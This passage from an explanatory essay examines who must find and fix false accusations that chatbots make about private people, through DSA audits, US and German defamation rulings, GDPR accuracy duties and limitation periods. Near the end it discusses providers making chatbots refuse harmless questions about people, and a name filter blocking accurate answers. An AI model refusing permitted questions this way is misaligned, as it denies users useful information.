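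On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot so designated, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. PPC Land (2026) reports that ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Its first independent audit should therefore be complete around the end of 2027 and published some months later.

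Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions about how the rules apply. One such question is what data researchers will be able to obtain on false statements about people. Even without reading conversations, researchers could ask OpenAI to count how many answers concern a named private person and how many of those allege wrongdoing. Someone would have to read a sample to find out how many of the allegations are false, which would raise privacy problems.

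An audit of that kind would measure the risk but would not tell the physiotherapist about the answer the landlord received. If it found that false accusations were common, though, the Commission could press OpenAI to reduce them. One possible measure would be an alert service for the people ChatGPT describes.

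## Courts and regulators on who has to look for errors

An audit under the Digital Services Act would examine how OpenAI handles risks in general. Whether anyone has to look for a false statement about one physiotherapist depends more on defamation and data protection law, especially on when a provider becomes responsible for what its system writes. If the provider becomes responsible only when she complains, it can wait until she does, but if it is responsible as soon as a landlord reads the answer, it has a reason to check before anyone complains.

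American defamation law also requires proof of fault. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Since the Supreme Court decided *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person has generally had to prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The American rulings on AI so far concern Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck and James Keene, whose cases have all proceeded on the basis that they are public figures, so the physiotherapist, as a private person, would have less to prove than these plaintiffs.

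### Waiting for a complaint

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who warned Jonathan Turley, argued in an early and influential paper, *Large Libel Models?* (2023), that a company can be liable if it learns that its model is producing a particular false accusation and lets it continue. He called this duty "notice-and-blocking", by analogy with the rules that make websites take down pirated material after a complaint. A chatbot has no page to take down, so its provider would have to stop the model from repeating the claim.

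The main argument for this rule is that nobody can investigate billions of statements, but a provider can investigate one that arrives with an explanation of what is wrong with it. The complaint also proves that the company knew about the problem. Volokh suggested that private people who could prove a loss might also sue over careless design, for example if a company never checked whether the newspaper quotations in its model's answers existed.

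The rule helps only people who already know about the statement. Starbuck and Keene could complain to Google because they had seen its answers. The physiotherapist doesn't know about the statement, so she can't complain, and a provider with duties only to complainants has no duty to her.

### Warnings and the Walters ruling

When Walters sued over the invented embezzlement, OpenAI argued that it was not at fault at all. Wang and Musser, in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, summarise two of its arguments: that users who have seen warnings about inaccuracies cannot reasonably take ChatGPT's answers as fact, and that no human can monitor those answers in real time.

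A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court emphasised four facts: ChatGPT had warned the reader, Frederick Riehl, that it could not open the document; OpenAI's terms of use mentioned inaccuracies; Riehl had the real complaint to compare with the answer; and he soon recognised the story as invented. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the answer as fact.

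The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew could invent false statements. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court replied that this would amount to strict liability (liability without fault), which Georgia's negligence standard does not allow. Walters also failed to show actual malice, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

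Wang and Musser, whose legal clinic at New York University filed a brief in the case, object that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as reliable while telling courts that nobody should believe it. They add that accepting the argument about real-time monitoring would leave people without a remedy even if a chatbot kept repeating the same accusation and the company knew about it.

The ruling also depends heavily on what Riehl knew. Quinn Emanuel note that it leaves open what happens when a reader does not realise that a statement is invented. The landlord has no court file to check the statement against, and he can't tell from a general warning which sentence is false. Even if he thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the story is true, he may choose another tenant.

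### Two cases against Google go ahead

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). She did not decide whether Google defamed him, because at this stage Delaware courts assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether he could possibly win.

Much of the case concerns what Google knew and when. Starbuck alleges that he publicly alerted the company on X in December 2023 after its chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. About ten weeks later she told him she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Google's legal department received two further notices, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements, all dated 14 August 2025 or later.

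Adams had not seen the two notices and did not know which statements they identified. She held that they might have covered the same accusations and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might then have done nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove this, because the law requires him to show what particular people at the company knew. Adams left open whether the legal department's knowledge counts.

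Google also argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about false claims from Google's AI, and he cited AI output that put the number of users given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was relying on a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams allowed the figure because it could be true. The figure is weak evidence because a chatbot normally cannot see other users' conversations and can make up numbers. Google's records would be much better evidence of how many people read the statements.

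Keene's case survived a similar challenge in September 2026, when Judge Thomas Durkin in Illinois allowed him to proceed over three AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the ruling. Google said its overviews carry a warning that they may include mistakes, but Keene's lawyer had run test searches in which no warning appeared. Durkin treated this as a factual dispute to resolve later.

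Durkin also rejected the comparison with Walters. Riehl chose to use a chatbot and had several signs that it was unreliable, whereas someone who googles "Jimmy Keene net worth" is looking for facts. Google argued that readers could check the linked Wikipedia page, which did not contain the false statements. Durkin answered that a citation makes an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts, so many people would see no need to check. His reasoning would apply well to a landlord who googled the physiotherapist.

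Keene still has to prove actual malice, according to Bot Mutiny. His amended complaint relies on his own warnings to Google and alleges that the company failed to take reasonable steps over the following seventeen months.

### What a provider has to know

None of these rulings holds that a provider is at fault merely because it knows its model sometimes makes things up. The Georgia court rejected that argument for both negligence and actual malice. Starbuck and Keene have stronger claims because they say they notified Google of false statements about them.

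The law is less clear when a provider knows that its system has invented one accusation about someone and the system then invents a different one. Starbuck's 2023 complaint was about the statement involving the white supremacist, while most of the statements in his lawsuit allege sexual misconduct or other crimes. Google argued that the earlier complaint concerned an older product, Bard. Adams declined to disregard the complaint, partly because Google had merged Bard into its current product, Gemini. If courts accept such evidence, a provider that receives one complaint would be wise to test what else its system produces about that person.

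For a private person, *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a case about a credit report, may be a better guide than any of these. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old Dun & Bradstreet employee had mistakenly attributed a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy to the company. Greenmoss's president found out only when he discussed financing with his bank, and Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell him who the subscribers were. The Supreme Court allowed Greenmoss to recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice, because the report did not concern a public issue.

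The case involved a conflation in a private report, which the victim learned of from a reader. It suggests that the physiotherapist could have a good claim over a false answer that very few people saw, provided she found out about it.

### Responsible from the start

European data protection law offers a basis for holding organisations responsible for errors even if nobody has complained. noyb, which represents Arve Hjalmar Holmen, argues that OpenAI violated the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR as soon as ChatGPT called him a murderer. That principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb treats OpenAI's warnings about errors as an admission that its model cannot comply.

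A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, supported part of this argument in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT. It concluded that warnings help users avoid misunderstandings but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

Providers can rely on the word "reasonable," because a step that is reasonable for a credit bureau with a file on each customer may be impossible for a company whose model composes new text for every user. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. OpenAI could do both without protecting anyone else its model falsely accuses.

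Another of noyb's requests would help more with discovery. The group asks the authority to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data and order the company to notify everyone who received the output. Nobody else is known to have received the story about Holmen, but the same order in the physiotherapist's case would require OpenAI to tell the landlord.

noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, and no decision appears to have been published. The question of which country should handle it may complicate the case. noyb argues that OpenAI's American company controls ChatGPT and that the Norwegian authority can therefore act. If OpenAI's Irish office is in charge of the processing, Ireland's regulator would normally lead.

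In April 2023, Italy's regulator set conditions for lifting a temporary ban on ChatGPT. One required OpenAI to let people, including those who didn't use the service, have false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The conditions gave people a way to complain but did not require OpenAI to search for errors about them. In December 2024, the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly over training data, transparency and age checks, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

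The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2025, ruling that an online marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser was entitled to use those data. Someone had posted a fake advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The ruling concerned users' advertisements and special categories of data, such as information about someone's sex life, so it does not settle what a chatbot provider must do. But it shows that European law can require a company to check content before anyone complains.

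### The Munich ruling

In 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews even without prior knowledge, which German law had required for autocomplete suggestions. The judges considered the overviews Google's own statements because they combined material from other websites into new claims (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The overviews had called one publisher "known" for shady practices and given users tips about the supposed scam.

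Google argued that users can follow the links and know AI can be wrong. The court replied that the overviews contained complete statements with no mention of doubt. It also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since none of the linked websites had made the accusations. Security Management adds that the court gave the overviews no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them.

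The ruling also states that Google could check each overview against the pages it links to. This would catch many fabrications but fewer conflations.

The temporary injunction covers only false claims about the two publishers, so it does not impose a general duty to check for errors. The decision is also preliminary, as UTS (2026) points out. The false claims appeared when someone searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The publishers found the claims themselves and sent Google a warning letter before going to court. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports that the injunction took effect immediately and that Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the claims. Google said it would appeal, arguing that the case concerned specific errors and not how AI Overviews work in general.

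A Hamburg court had reached a similar result in September 2025, when it temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact is funded. According to Forrester, two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

### Judging the design and the testing

American courts could also judge providers by how carefully they build and test their systems. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argued that liability for AI speech depends closely on technical design, and that AI should not have blanket immunity. They noted that developers already test their models for false accusations, and urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

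A product's design affects its maker's legal risk partly because of Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, notes that courts distinguish between hosting other people's content and helping to create it. A search engine that quotes a newspaper exactly therefore faces less legal risk than one that writes its own summary.

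Wang and Musser describe two ways to show negligence without making every error grounds for a lawsuit. A plaintiff could show that the provider had an alternative design that would have reduced hallucinations without making the product much less useful, or that it failed to monitor its system properly after release. The second approach would make looking for errors part of the provider's duty of care, even if nobody had complained.

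The physiotherapist's lawyer could propose an alternative design, citing the experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which GPT-5 declined to answer whenever its two answers disagreed. This removed far more wrong answers than correct ones. The provider could reply that users would lose one correct answer in seven, and that the method would not have caught a conflation that appeared in both answers. A jury would have to decide whether avoiding the wrong answers justified losing the correct ones, with no agreed standard for how often a chatbot may falsely accuse a private person. Published tests that counted such accusations would make the comparison much easier.

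This approach requires providers to do more than wait for letters, and it is fairer to them than liability for every mistake. But the physiotherapist could still sue for negligence only after she learned of the statement, and she would need expert witnesses and access to the provider's internal records. Regulators are better placed to enforce a duty to test because they don't have to wait for a victim to sue.

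### When the time to sue runs out

A subject who discovers a false statement late may have lost the right to sue over it. The time limit for defamation claims is one year in England and in many American states, including Illinois and New York, and two or three years in most other states. The period normally starts when a reader receives the statement, whether or not the subject knows about it.

Some American courts make an exception called the *discovery rule*, which starts the time limit for suing when the subject learned of the statement or reasonably should have. The Illinois Supreme Court applied it in 1975 to a false Dun & Bradstreet credit report. It reasoned that the subject has little chance of seeing such reports because, unlike newspaper articles, they go privately to subscribers. A private chatbot answer seems at least as hard for its subject to discover. But New York does not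 apply the rule to defamation. California's Supreme Court refused in 2007 to apply it to a published interview transcript because the transcript was not confidential, even though fewer than ten copies existed.

A provider could argue that the physiotherapist should have discovered the accusation earlier by asking the chatbot about herself. That argument would be weak if the error were rare, since she could easily ask ten times and get ten accurate answers. It would be stronger if the accusation were in an AI Overview that appeared every time someone searched for her name.

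Courts will also have to decide whether each new answer starts a new period for suing. It would under the old English rule, which in 1849 let the Duke of Brunswick sue over a 17-year-old newspaper article because his servant had just bought a back copy from the publisher. Most American states have since adopted a *single publication rule*, which treats all copies of one edition as a single publication and starts the period when the first is published. England adopted a version of this rule in 2013 for statements to the public that remain substantially the same.

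Suppose the chatbot first told someone about the fraud conviction in March 2024, then told the landlord in March 2025 and an employer in March 2026. The physiotherapist learned of all three answers in June 2026. With a one-year limit, she would face these deadlines:

| How the court counts | First reader's answer | Landlord's answer | Employer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One publication, from the first answer | March 2025, too late | March 2025, too late | March 2025, too late |
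| Separate publications, each from its own date | March 2025, too late | March 2026, too late | March 2027 |
| From the date she found out | June 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |

The provider could argue that the three answers are like three copies of one edition because they make the same accusation. The physiotherapist could reply that the model wrote each answer separately, for a different person and probably in different words. American courts usually treat a new edition aimed at a new audience as a new publication, which supports her. A stored AI Overview shown unchanged to a thousand people looks more like a single edition. No court appears to have decided whether each AI answer is a new publication, and Starbuck and Keene avoided part of this problem by listing recent answers with their dates.

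Whether each answer counts as a new publication also affects fault, because American courts judge actual malice by what the defendant knew at the time of publication. If all the answers were one publication dating from the first, a later complaint would come too late to show that the provider knew. If each answer is a new publication, the provider has already been warned when an answer repeats the accusation after a complaint.

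Other rules give more time to people who find out late. English judges can extend the one-year limit after considering when the claimant learned the facts. In Germany, claimants usually have three years from the end of the year in which they learned of the claim or would have learned of it without gross negligence. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows two years from discovery, but no more than five from the violation. A similar outer limit for AI answers would protect providers from very old claims, but it would do little to help the physiotherapist if the landlord's chat had already disappeared.

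### Reasons to look and reasons not to

If a provider is liable only for false statements it knows about, searching for them can create evidence against it. Suppose its monitor flags the accusation against the physiotherapist, nobody corrects it, and another landlord receives it a month later. The physiotherapist's lawyer can obtain the flag and argue that the provider ignored a warning. A provider without a monitor could argue, as OpenAI did successfully against Walters, that nobody there knew.

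False alarms make this worse. If only one flag in seven is a real error, as in the earlier example, a provider may have millions of unresolved warnings in its files. A court might not treat an unread flag as knowledge, since the test in American law is what the responsible people knew. But that would give the provider a reason not to have people read the flags, even though human review is the most important check for a conflation.

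Online services faced the same problem in the 1990s. In 1991, CompuServe escaped liability for a libel in a newsletter that it carried but did not review. Four years later, a New York court held Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to stop the law from penalising companies that screened content. The Digital Services Act contains a similar protection for companies that voluntarily look for illegal content. However, it applies to material from users, so it probably would not cover text that a provider's own model writes.

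Lawmakers could, for example, bar plaintiffs from using an AI provider's test results to prove it knew about an error if the provider corrected serious errors within a set time. This protection should not cover errors the provider found but did not correct. Lawyers at White & Case already advise companies to audit their models and keep records, because these can show good faith. That advice is sound for companies that can act on what they find. A negligence rule that counted failure to monitor against companies would give the others a reason to start monitoring.

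Under strict liability, providers would no longer benefit from not knowing about errors, but they might respond by refusing to answer. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to become cautious and stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others. Private people bring a provider little traffic, so refusing questions about them is probably cheaper than checking the answers. Like ChatGPT's filter on certain names, these refusals would block useful answers, including accurate warnings about people who had harmed others, along with false ones. A rule that targeted unsupported allegations of wrongdoing would give providers less reason to refuse harmless questions.

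Even strict liability gives providers less reason to look for errors than it seems to, because they pay only for the ones somebody discovers. Suppose a false accusation does €10,000 of harm on average, and one victim in 1,000 finds out and wins full compensation. The provider then pays an average of €10 per accusation, so it would save money by skipping any check that costs more than €10 per accusation prevented. To make the provider bear the full cost, courts would have to award each successful victim €10 million. If landlords and employers had to show people the AI statements they had read about them, more victims would know they had a claim, and the provider would expect to pay more without such large awards.
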